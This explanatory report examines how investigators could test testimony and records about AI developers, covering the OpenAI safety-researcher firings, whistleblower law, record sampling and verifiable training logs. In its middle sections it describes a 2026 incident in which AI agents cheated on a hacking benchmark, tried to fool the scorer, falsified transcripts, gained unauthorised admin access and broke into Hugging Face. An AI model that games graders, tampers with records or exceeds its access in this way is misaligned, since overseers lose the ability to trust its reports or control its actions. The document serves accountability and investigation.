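The witness may draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate observation. Thirty thousand chips running for six weeks supply about 30 million chip-hours, or roughly 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. That is above the EU threshold but less than half of California's, so whether the model exceeds California's threshold depends on how much compute had gone into it before this job, which she may not know.

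Courts treat the three parts differently. She can testify to what she saw. Her calculation is closer to expert opinion, so the state would probably have an expert redo it from the records. What her manager said may be hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it says is true. US courts generally exclude hearsay because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it, but the rule has many exceptions.

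One of these lets a party in federal court use an employee's statement against the employer if it concerned the employee's job and the employee made it while working there. The manager's remark would probably qualify. California's courts are stricter and generally require that the company had authorised the person to speak for it on the subject, which usually means someone senior. A case under SB 53 would normally be in a California court, so the state might have to question the manager under oath instead of relying on the engineer's memory of the conversation.

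A second-hand statement can also be evidence of something other than its truth. If the engineer warned her manager in May that the model had passed the threshold, the state can use the warning to show that the manager had notice, even if her arithmetic was wrong. This helps prove the fourth fact in a charge, that responsible people knew. The EU's courts decide how reliable each piece of evidence is and have no general ban on hearsay.

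Other second-hand statements are useful only as leads. In a letter to OpenAI on September 9, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) quoted an unnamed OpenAI employee's remark, published in *Time* magazine, that the Hugging Face intrusion felt externally like "a big warning shot". The employee then mentioned related incidents inside the company. A court would be unlikely to accept an unnamed person's remark in a magazine as proof of those incidents. Blumenthal based his first question on the remark, which was sensible because OpenAI's answer would be the company's own statement.

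### Testing an account

The engineer's account is stronger evidence if the company's access records show that she could open the scheduler during those six weeks. An investigator should check this first, because people in a large company learn a lot about projects they have never worked on. A dated note she made at the time is also better evidence than her memory a year later, particularly if the story has since been in the news.

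Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns showed in 1978 that later information can distort a memory. People saw slides of a car at a road sign, then answered a question that mentioned either the correct sign or a different one. When later asked to pick out the slide they had seen, 75% of those given the accurate question chose correctly, compared with 41% of those given the misleading one. An investigator should therefore take a witness's account before showing her any logs or telling her what colleagues have said.

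Checkable details are probably the best guide to whether an account is true. If an engineer says that a training job crashed one weekend and restarted on fewer chips, the scheduler's logs should record it. The best details are ones that no newspaper has printed. Her account should also stay the same in substance each time she gives it, although honest people often get small things wrong. Two witnesses who use identical phrases may have rehearsed.

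Nearly everyone at an AI company has a motive to slant their account. A dismissed employee may want revenge, while a current one may own shares that would lose value if the company were charged. Rejecting every witness with a motive would leave almost nobody to interview. It's more useful to look for statements a witness made before the motive arose, such as a complaint a dismissed employee sent while she still had her job.

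Several witnesses add little if they all have the same source. Five engineers who read one Slack message can prove that somebody posted it, but they are no better than one engineer as evidence that it was accurate. Testimony from a cloud provider's technician who replaced failed chips during the same six weeks would support the message much more, because he would know about the job through his own work at another company.

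A witness may be most useful for identifying records by name. The engineer could tell the state the code name of a model the company had never mentioned, which chat channel the team used, and who kept the spreadsheet for allocating chips. The state could then request those records by name, and perhaps make its case without calling her to testify. If the company denied that the spreadsheet existed, her testimony would give the state grounds to ask a judge to investigate.

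### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, and Korbak was its technical contact for the outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

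The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. On September 1 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source of the leak.

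OpenAI's security staff called the three researchers into meetings in September and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff saw that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then Redwood Research's chief scientist, and METR had contracted him to help analyse the Hugging Face logs. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 pm, and dismissed them.

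OpenAI first said the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. On October 9, after the researchers published a letter about their dismissal, it said it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the firings. OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly what information the three mishandled.

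The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that, in their letter, they deny being The Information's source and say they dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". Greenblatt also denies giving confidential information to The Information.

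The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different explanation. Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak says it objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang says it accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself.

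The researchers have first-hand knowledge of what they sent to Greenblatt, and the security team of what it found on the phones. Balesni and Korbak partly support each other about OpenAI's reasons, but they wrote a letter together, so they aren't independent witnesses. Both sides also have obvious motives, since the researchers' reputations are at stake and OpenAI doesn't want to look like a company that punishes dissent.

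Records could settle much of the dispute. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible, and that he removed company secrets from the copy he shared. Some trace of that permission should exist, as should the copy. Wang's request to give up access to the inbox should be in the IT department's files. But the messages that disappeared could have contained a leak or cleared the researchers, and if no copy survives, nobody can check. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and if he's right, their use is weak evidence of a leak.

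Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman on October 29 and asked him to answer 11 sets of questions by November 13. Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*, reports that they asked what the three fired researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and wanted a promise that it would not fire people who share safety information. No reply appears to be public, though OpenAI may have answered privately. According to Casar's office, OpenAI had replied on August 31 to an earlier letter from Casar, who then complained of its "unwillingness" to provide what he had asked for.

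Future witnesses may be more cautious whichever account is right. Wang has said she worries that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid. This is second-hand evidence from someone in dispute with the company, but the fear is plausible. If OpenAI's account is accurate, careful employees have less to worry about, but they can't know what is prohibited while OpenAI keeps the details private. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may talk to auditors. Such rules would also help OpenAI, because it could cite the one an employee had broken.

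An investigator who interviewed the three about undisclosed training should expect OpenAI's lawyers to call them bitter former employees. The investigator could answer by relying on what they wrote before September. For example, before his dismissal, Balesni posted Greenblatt's proposal about visible reasoning in a Slack channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki. OpenAI should still have that message.

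### Whom the law protects

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety groups and that there probably shouldn't be one (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). He said existing law protects Californians who report to the government, to law enforcement or inside their company, but not those who report to private third parties or the press. He had no firm view on whether OpenAI was right to fire the three employees.

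| | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and board members | Employees and contractors |
| Which disclosures | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act, among other EU laws | Breaches of federal law involving AI, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger |
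| To whom | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate | An internal channel or a public authority; the public in limited cases | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or a manager or internal investigator |
| Remedy | Court orders against retaliation, and legal fees | Compensation and interim relief, under each country's law | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

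SB 53's definition of who is covered is the narrowest of the three. It probably includes a researcher who investigates sandbox escapes, but the engineer who saw the scheduler might not qualify, because running training jobs isn't the same as managing their risks. She could still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of state or federal law to the government or to somebody at the company with authority to deal with it.

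SB 53 might still help the fired researchers if they could link their dismissals to concerns they raised internally. Balesni says he discussed his proposal with a senior executive, and Korbak says he objected internally that METR wouldn't get enough access. A researcher who sued would have to show that he reasonably believed OpenAI's activities posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or broke SB 53. He would also have to show that raising the concern contributed to his dismissal. If he succeeded, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway, which would be hard to do without disclosing what its investigation had found.

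The EU directive is broader, and since August 2026 it has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It also covers going public when the authorities fail to act in time, or when the whistleblower has reasonable grounds to believe the public is in imminent danger. But an engineer in San Francisco may not be able to rely on it against an American employer.

The American bill grew out of a dispute at OpenAI. In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public letter asking for better protection, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The next month, OpenAI whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's employment agreements could penalise workers who raised concerns with federal regulators, as Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024)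 reports. OpenAI said it had voided its non-disparagement terms and that its policy protected the right to go to any government agency. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had asked to see the agreements, introduced the bill in May 2025. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

### Anonymous accounts

Many insiders choose to speak anonymously rather than rely on these laws. *Anonymous Sources*, a collection of cases by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, covers 30 selected anonymous disclosures between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of them about AI safety. AIWI says this was more than all the named cases it had documented over almost a decade. Most of the 16 became public through the press.

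An anonymous account can be as good as a named one if it comes with a document that somebody can authenticate. In August 2025 an anonymous Meta employee revealed a 200-page internal policy that allowed the company's chatbots to engage children in "sensual" conversations. Meta confirmed that the document was real and revised it, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies. AIWI also credits anonymous disclosures with a French police raid on xAI's offices, but the raid came only days after the related newspaper story, and the police may well have already planned it.

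When no document supports a source's account, it matters a good deal whether the investigator knows who the source is. A source who is anonymous only to the public can still show the investigator an employee badge, explain how she knows something and answer awkward questions. If the investigator doesn't know her identity, her access and motives are very hard to check, and several anonymous tips may all come from one person.

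Details that make an account easy to check also make its source easy to find. If only nine people knew a training run's code name, a tip that includes it is probably genuine, but the company has only nine suspects. AIWI describes a report that OpenAI built a custom version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, and gave it news articles to identify employees who could have leaked the information in them. That report came mainly from one anonymous source, so it too is hard to test.

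A state that receives such a tip could ask the company about every model it trained that year on more than a given number of chips, without mentioning the code name. The request would cover the suspected run without revealing what the state had heard, and the source might never have to testify.

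## Are the records complete and unaltered?

Investigators can rarely prove that a developer's records are complete, but they can often estimate how much is missing by comparing two sets of records that should agree. It's harder to prove that nobody altered the records. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face made this harder still, because the AI agents whose actions the records described had tried to falsify them.

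### A week in July

From July 7, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Each agent worked in its own sandbox and had to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. Around 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way, according to the test's creators, and many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. On July 8 some of them began leaving each other messages on an internal server. On July 10 they found Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and announced the intrusion on July 21.

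The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. They concluded that the agents could already produce the test's answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Hugging Face had inferred that the intruder wanted the solutions. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, which gave them a reason to tamper with the transcripts.

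### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The researchers originally had two days at OpenAI's offices. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial copy of the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and the full board, which had 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files, and the researchers pieced them together into more than 70,000 messages and files. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. Over six days in total, they spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to find out how the company had put the datasets together.

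OpenAI had found the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain, a method that tends to find what the searcher already knows about. On their second visit, the researchers picked 100 messages from the board at random and judged that 15 were about the attack. They could trace only three of those 15 to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI searched harder and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, traced 25% of them, and estimated the true share at roughly 30% after allowing for failed matches.

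OpenAI had used a sensible method to choose a large set of records, and the set still lacked about 70% of the relevant activity. METR had asked for broader data on August 3, but OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing set because a complete one would take much longer to assemble. After the test, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message board during the period and invited the researchers back for a third visit. The search produced 1,196 transcripts. Some were already in the first set, so the combined total was about 1,300.

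### Tracing 100 messages

The researchers repeated the completeness test on the larger set:

1. They drew 100 messages at random from those posted on the board between July 7 and 13, leaving out file fragments.
2. An AI agent searched every transcript for the action that wrote each message.
3. If it couldn't find the action, it looked for an agent whose name or work showed that it had probably written the message.

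Of 100 messages, the search matched 93 to an exact action and six to a probable author, and found nothing for the last one. METR concluded that its transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but captured only a bit over 90% of that activity. Many transcripts had gaps or ended early, partly because the agents' computing environments sometimes reset to an earlier state, which wiped the recent part of the record.

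In a sample of 100, finding 93 is consistent with a true figure of about 86% to 97%, and finding 99 is consistent with about 95% to nearly 100%. A "bit over 90%" is a reasonable best estimate, but "well over 95%" is slightly more confident than this sample alone can support.

The test also can't detect an agent that attacked Hugging Face without posting on the board. The agents shared some information elsewhere, although OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95% of their unauthorised messages on that server. Both sets of records came from OpenAI, so if the company had deleted an agent's transcript, the test could have exposed the gap only if it had left the agent's messages in place. An investigator who suspects deliberate concealment should draw the sample from records that somebody else holds, such as Hugging Face's logs.

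The same test would work on a suspected training run. An investigator could pick 100 random hours of busy chip time from a cloud provider's monitoring data and ask the developer for the matching scheduler entries. If the developer had no entry for 20 of them, its scheduler records would be missing roughly a fifth of the work.

### What the agents altered

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, so that the recorded command or result didn't match what had happened. In one, the recorded output of a command was "SPOOFTEST" when it should have been "REAL". All the falsified entries METR found were small tests like this and were obvious to a reader. Many agents also wanted to edit their transcripts after the fact, but METR found none that succeeded.

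They couldn't rule out subtler tampering, but they argue that it's unlikely because these crude tests are far from a forgery that leaves no trace, and they would expect to have seen some attempts in between. This is a decent argument, but it depends on being able to recognise those attempts. An earlier automated search for deception missed the falsified entries, and the later search that found them still missed several known cases.

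Agents may have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on July 20. By July 19, they had gained administrator access to the cluster running the server, which probably made it fairly easy to edit or delete messages. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed much, because they had little reason to and because, in the transcripts it had, agents sometimes tried to delete messages but never succeeded. But METR had no transcripts from the last few days before the copy, so it couldn't check whether agents altered messages then.

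OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the researchers noticed no sign that it had removed anything. The only tampering they found was by the agents. The transcript of an agent that expects to be graded is less safe to treat as neutral than other machine records. Investigators usually trust those records because software such as a scheduler has no motive to falsify them, but an agent that expects a grade might.

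### Rebuilt times and credulous software

The transcripts included approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct those timestamps with the time and computing power available. An investigator needs them because a charge may depend on whether something happened before or after a warning.

The researchers estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, assuming that the steps in between were evenly spaced. To test this, they hid a known time, estimated it from its neighbours and measured the error, in about 139,000 cases. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, 99.8% were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours out. The test over-represented stretches with many clock readings. The estimated times are good enough to show how an attack developed over several days,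 but they might not show whether an agent acted before or after a particular email unless there was a clock reading nearby.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, using roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The model made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, including leaving a large amount of data out of one chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. In an interview for The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk called the model's analysis "very credulous" because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. In one case, an agent gave an innocent description of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and the model's write-up didn't make clear that the description was deceptive.

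GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that its analysis was deliberately false. A defence lawyer would use that to challenge the analysis. An investigator could reduce the problem by using another developer's model as a second reader and having people read every passage that the case depends on. The investigator could also get a rough miss rate by planting falsified entries in the transcripts and counting how many the software finds.

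### Who set the limits

OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13. The company said it chose these dates because a model first gained administrator access to the server on June 26 and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. This left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May, which would probably interest someone investigating undisclosed training more than the attack itself. Between July 13 and 19, agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Platformer points out that this was outside METR's scope and that OpenAI wrote little about it in its own report.

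OpenAI could also remove anything non-public from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 excerpts, and cut some context about how the main model had been trained and used, citing intellectual property. METR stated that, except where noted in its report, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Those conclusions concerned how the agents behaved, so someone trying to establish whether a training run had been disclosed would still want the context that OpenAI cut.

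The researchers also couldn't run the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that even its own researchers couldn't use it. An encrypted model still exists, so a court could order the company to make it available. METR had called for more access than it got. It wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

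Critics have focused on these limits. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI had dictated the terms. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cited the six days of access and the unreliable AI analysis, and called the result "not exactly a complete study". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's own report omitted the exact prompt it had given the agents.

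METR addresses some of these concerns in its report. It says it took no payment beyond the computing credits, found OpenAI's staff forthcoming, and thinks the exercise sets "an excellent precedent". It also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in again affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions.

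The critics are right that OpenAI controlled which questions the researchers could ask. Their criticism is less convincing if they mean that OpenAI gave the researchers a harmless selection of data, because OpenAI confirmed the gap in the first set with its own larger test and then supplied most of the missing data. But a developer hiding a training run could share just as much data if it had first excluded the dates of that run. An official investigator would need the power to choose the dates.

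OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo Research has better terms on redactions. The terms, as quoted by thezvi, let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. They also let Apollo explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

### How many records to check

An investigator who can't read every record can check a random sample. If a share f of the records is false and the investigator checks n of them, then:

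Chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fraction f of the records are false and an investigator checks n records at random, the chance of finding no false ones is (1 − f)^n. If 1% are false and the investigator checks 300, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The size of the archive hardly matters, provided it is much larger than the sample.

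The formula assumes that the investigator can recognise a false record by looking at it. If not, the chances get much worse.

| Share of false records the investigator would recognise | Chance of finding at least one among 300 | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | About 300 |
| Half | 78% | About 600 |
| One in ten | 26% | About 3,000 |

Finding no recognisably false records in a random sample of 300 suggests that they make up fewer than 1% of the archive. This is reassuring about the archive as a whole, but much less so about a particular training run, which somebody might be able to hide by altering only a few entries. If one record in 30,000 is false, a random sample of 300 has a 1% chance of including it. The investigator should therefore check the most important records individually against bills, telemetry or another company's files. The investigator, not the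 developer, should also choose the random sample.

### Preservation, custody and hashes

All these tests require that the records still exist. In the US, the duty to preserve relevant evidence begins when a party reasonably expects a lawsuit, even if nobody has asked for the evidence yet. Lawyers usually send a letter naming the systems whose records they want preserved, so that the other side can't later claim it didn't know.

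If a letter isn't enough, a court can issue a preservation order. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because news organisations suing the company wanted them as evidence. OpenAI objected that this forced it to keep conversations its users had chosen to delete. The obligation to keep new logs ended that September. An order about a suspected training run would raise fewer privacy problems but could be expensive, since it might cover thousands of large checkpoints. Such an order should first suspend automatic deletion of chip telemetry.

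On July 5, a week before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took an internal server offline and preserved its storage after agents had compromised the server and caused an outage. The preserved copy can't show what happened in the later attack, but it could help an investigator test OpenAI's account of late June, which METR barely examined.

A copy is more convincing with a chain of custody, which is a written record of who held it, when, and what they did with it. For the message board, the chain would start with whoever made the copy on July 20 and cover the 11 days before METR received it. US courts often admit evidence despite a gap in the chain, but the other side can use the gap to challenge the evidence.

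Investigators can also calculate a hash of each file, a short code derived from the file's contents. Changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, and with a good modern method, there is no known practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If an investigator records the hash when copying a file, anyone can recalculate it later to check whether the file has changed. US federal courts let a qualified person certify a digital copy this way, usually without having to testify.

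A hash can't show that a file was accurate to begin with. If OpenAI had hashed its copy of the board on July 20, the hash would reveal any later change, but not an edit an agent had made on July 19. Independent copies can help detect such earlier edits. If a system sends each log entry straight to storage that neither the developer's staff nor its agents can edit, any later change to the original will make it differ from the copy.

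### Penalties for lost evidence

Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to keep. In US federal courts, the penalty for losing electronic evidence depends on how it was lost. If a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the information, it can't be replaced from another source, and the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm, such as allowing evidence about the loss at trial.

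The harshest penalties require proof that the party that lost the information intended to deprive the other side of it. The judge can then tell the jury to presume that the lost material was unfavourable to that party, or decide the case against it. California's state courts can impose a similar range of penalties, but they generally do not penalise companies that lose data through routine deletion in good faith. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is also a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

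Google faced one of these penalties in an antitrust case brought by Epic Games, a video game company. Google had left employees to decide whether to keep chat messages that otherwise disappeared after 24 hours. In 2023, Judge James Donato told the jury that it could infer that the deleted messages would have been unfavourable to Google. The jury found for Epic, though it had also seen plenty of other evidence.

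No court appears to have decided what happens if a company's AI agents destroy the evidence. The company might well avoid the harshest penalties by arguing that it never intended the loss. But if it still let its agents access the only copy of its logs after the events of July 2026, it would have more trouble arguing that it took reasonable steps to preserve them.

### Training histories that outsiders can check

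Researchers have proposed systems that would make training records easier to trust from the start. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early design:

1. At random moments, each AI chip saves a snapshot of the part of the model's weights in its memory and records the snapshot's hash.
2. The developer keeps a history of the run, including its data, settings and checkpoints.
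3. An inspector examines a random sample of chips and asks for the history behind each hash.
4. The two sides verify together that the history would really have produced those weights.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips about as fast as an H100, and each saves a snapshot every ten days on average. Shavit calculated that if the limit was roughly 10^25 FLOP, an inspector would need to examine about 770 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a prohibited run within 30 days. If the limit was 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, about 60 a year would be enough, because a bigger run uses more of the chips. The calculation covers only runs that use at least twice the limit.

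Shavit presented this as a high-level design with unsolved problems. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and he knew of no straightforward way for a chip to tell training apart from other heavy computing. He based the fourth step on proof-of-learning, an earlier version of the re-running check used in compute accounting. According to *SciCheck* (2026), later research showed that someone could forge logs that pass this check using less computing than honest training requires.

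Saved weights are not enough to re-run a step of training. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which proposes a way for customers to check fine-tuning they have paid another company to do, explains that an auditor also needs the internal state of the software that adjusts the weights, the state of the random-number generator and the exact position in the training data. An investigator asking a developer to preserve checkpoints should therefore request these three items along with the weights.

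Even with everything saved, two machines can get slightly different results from the same training step. Chips round off their calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the answer. The company Gensyn tackled this in *OPEN-1B* (2026) by fixing the order of operations throughout training, so that anyone can replay a step on a single ordinary machine and get exactly the same result. It published the data, code and every intermediate checkpoint, which leading developers would be very unlikely to do. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, use a check that needs less computation. It compares quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour and re-runs only occasional parts of the training. They tested it on runs for models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, so it's unclear how well it would work on the largest ones.

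Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording what enters and leaves a data centre. A device on the data centre's external connection would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspector, while the developer kept the traffic. If the inspector later questioned a particular hour, the developer would have to give a secure facility data that matched the hashes. The facility would re-run the declared work and check that it produced the same outputs. The inspector would never see the developer's data directly.

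This design wouldn't directly stop a secret training run inside the building, but it should make it harder to get the finished model out unnoticed. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case a developer with 200,000 chips could still send out about 40 megabits of hidden data per second, enough to remove a one-terabyte model in under three days. They suggest ways to reduce this. Nobody has built the full device, and their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, compared with 100,000 for a typical data-centre link. The design also assumes that data has no other way out of the building, and they leave the physical monitoring needed to ensure that to others.

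## What if records and testimony disagree?

When records and testimony disagree, an investigator should find out why before deciding which to believe. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, many of them because an accounting system called Horizon showed that money was missing. Many insisted they had taken nothing. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions. English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and most of the accused had no way to get that evidence.

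An AI developer's logs deserve the same caution, especially since agents falsified some of the transcripts from July 2026. But a witness who contradicts a log may also be wrong, for example because she is thinking of a different model or repeating a colleague's mistake.

### Reasons for a mismatch

Suppose a server log shows that a company deployed a model on March 3, but the product manager testifies that deployment began on May 10. She could be lying, but there are at least seven other possible explanations.

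| Possible cause | How it could produce the mismatch | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Different meanings | The log counts use by staff as deployment, and the manager counts only use by customers | The company's written definition, and the list of accounts with access |
| Different dates | The log gives the day the servers loaded the model, and the manager gives the day of the announcement | Usage logs and the announcement itself |
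| Different versions | The log refers to an early checkpoint, and the manager means the finished model | The checkpoint's identifier in the serving configuration |
| A missing record | Staff withdrew the model on March 4, but that entry no longer exists | Bills and usage counts for March and April |
| Faulty memory | The manager has confused two launches | Her calendar and messages from the time |
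| An author without direct knowledge | Somebody filled in the date later from an old project plan | The entry's edit history, and an interview with whoever wrote it |
| Alteration | Somebody changed the date afterwards | A backup, or a copy held outside the company |
| Lying | The manager knows that customers had the model in March and denies it | Messages showing what she knew, and a reason to deny it |

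It makes sense to first check what the words mean, because that may take only one question. Engineers use "deploy" for almost anything that runs on a server, which is much broader than its meaning in the state AI laws. "Reviewed" is just as ambiguous. If a safety team tested a model for weeks but the committee that approves releases never discussed it, two honest people could disagree about whether the company reviewed it.

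A missing record is harder to interpret. Suppose a witness says that a safety committee reviewed a model in June, but the committee's files contain no minutes of that meeting. If the committee kept minutes of all 25 of its other reviews that year, then probably either the June review didn't happen or somebody removed the minutes. If it kept minutes of only 15 of them, the missing June minutes mean little. The investigator therefore has to check the committee's records of its reviews of other models as well as the one in dispute.

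Causes can also combine. The manager may have forgotten the March test and then, after seeing the log, lied to avoid admitting that her first answer was wrong. To show that her first answer was a lie, the investigator would need evidence that she knew the truth when she gave it. A message she sent that morning about the March customers would be much better evidence of this than the server log.

### How to work through a dispute

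An investigator can approach most disputes of this kind in six steps:

1. **Fix the exact proposition.** "The company secretly deployed the model" is too vague to test. "On March 3, at least one outside customer could send requests to this checkpoint" is specific enough to check.
2. **Build a timeline.** Each entry should give its source and how precise the date is. It should also separate the day something happened from the day somebody wrote it down.
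3. **Find the original record and its author.** A board slide may copy its date from a spreadsheet, which may copy it from a plan. Those are three documents but only one source, and the plan's author may not know what happened later.
4. **Take the witness's account before showing any documents.** The witness can then look at the records and explain any differences.
5. **Seek a third source.** This should be someone who learned about the event independently, such as a cloud provider or a customer.
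6. **Record what remains unresolved.** The investigator should list the explanations that still fit the evidence and say what would decide between them.

The order matters because each later step depends on how the first is worded. If the question is whether customers had access, even a reliable cloud bill for 10,000 chips won't settle it.

### Asking before showing

In *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (2006), Maria Hartwig, Pär Anders Granhag and colleagues tested whether interviewers do better when they learn to hold back their evidence. Of the 82 people who played suspects, half stole a wallet from a briefcase and half handled the briefcase for an innocent reason, so the evidence, including fingerprints, looked much the same for everyone.

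Each suspect was then interviewed by one of 82 Swedish police trainees, half of whom had been trained in how to use evidence. The training taught them to ask for a free account first, then ask about the details the evidence covered without revealing it. The trained group disclosed the evidence only afterwards. The other trainees could use the evidence however they liked.

Trained interviewers correctly judged whether the suspect was lying in 85.4% of cases (35 of 41). Untrained interviewers were right in 56.1% (23 of 41), not much better than chance. Liars contradicted the evidence more often when the interviewer was trained. This makes sense because a guilty person who doesn't know about the fingerprints has a reason to avoid mentioning the briefcase, while an innocent person can say that she moved it.

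With only 41 interviews in each group, the true accuracy of trained interviewers could plausibly be from about 72% to 93%. The experiment compared a whole training course with no training, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the timing alone. The suspects faced no real punishment and had no lawyers. They were describing something simple that had just happened, whereas an AI executive may have to remember a meeting from 18 months ago.

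Half of the suspects were lying, which is probably a much higher share than an investigator would find among a company's staff. Suppose 10 out of 100 employees are lying and the interviewer judges both liars and honest people correctly 85% of the time. The interviewer would suspect eight or nine of the liars, but also 13 or 14 honest employees. A contradiction between an interview and a record is therefore a reason to look for more evidence before accusing anyone.

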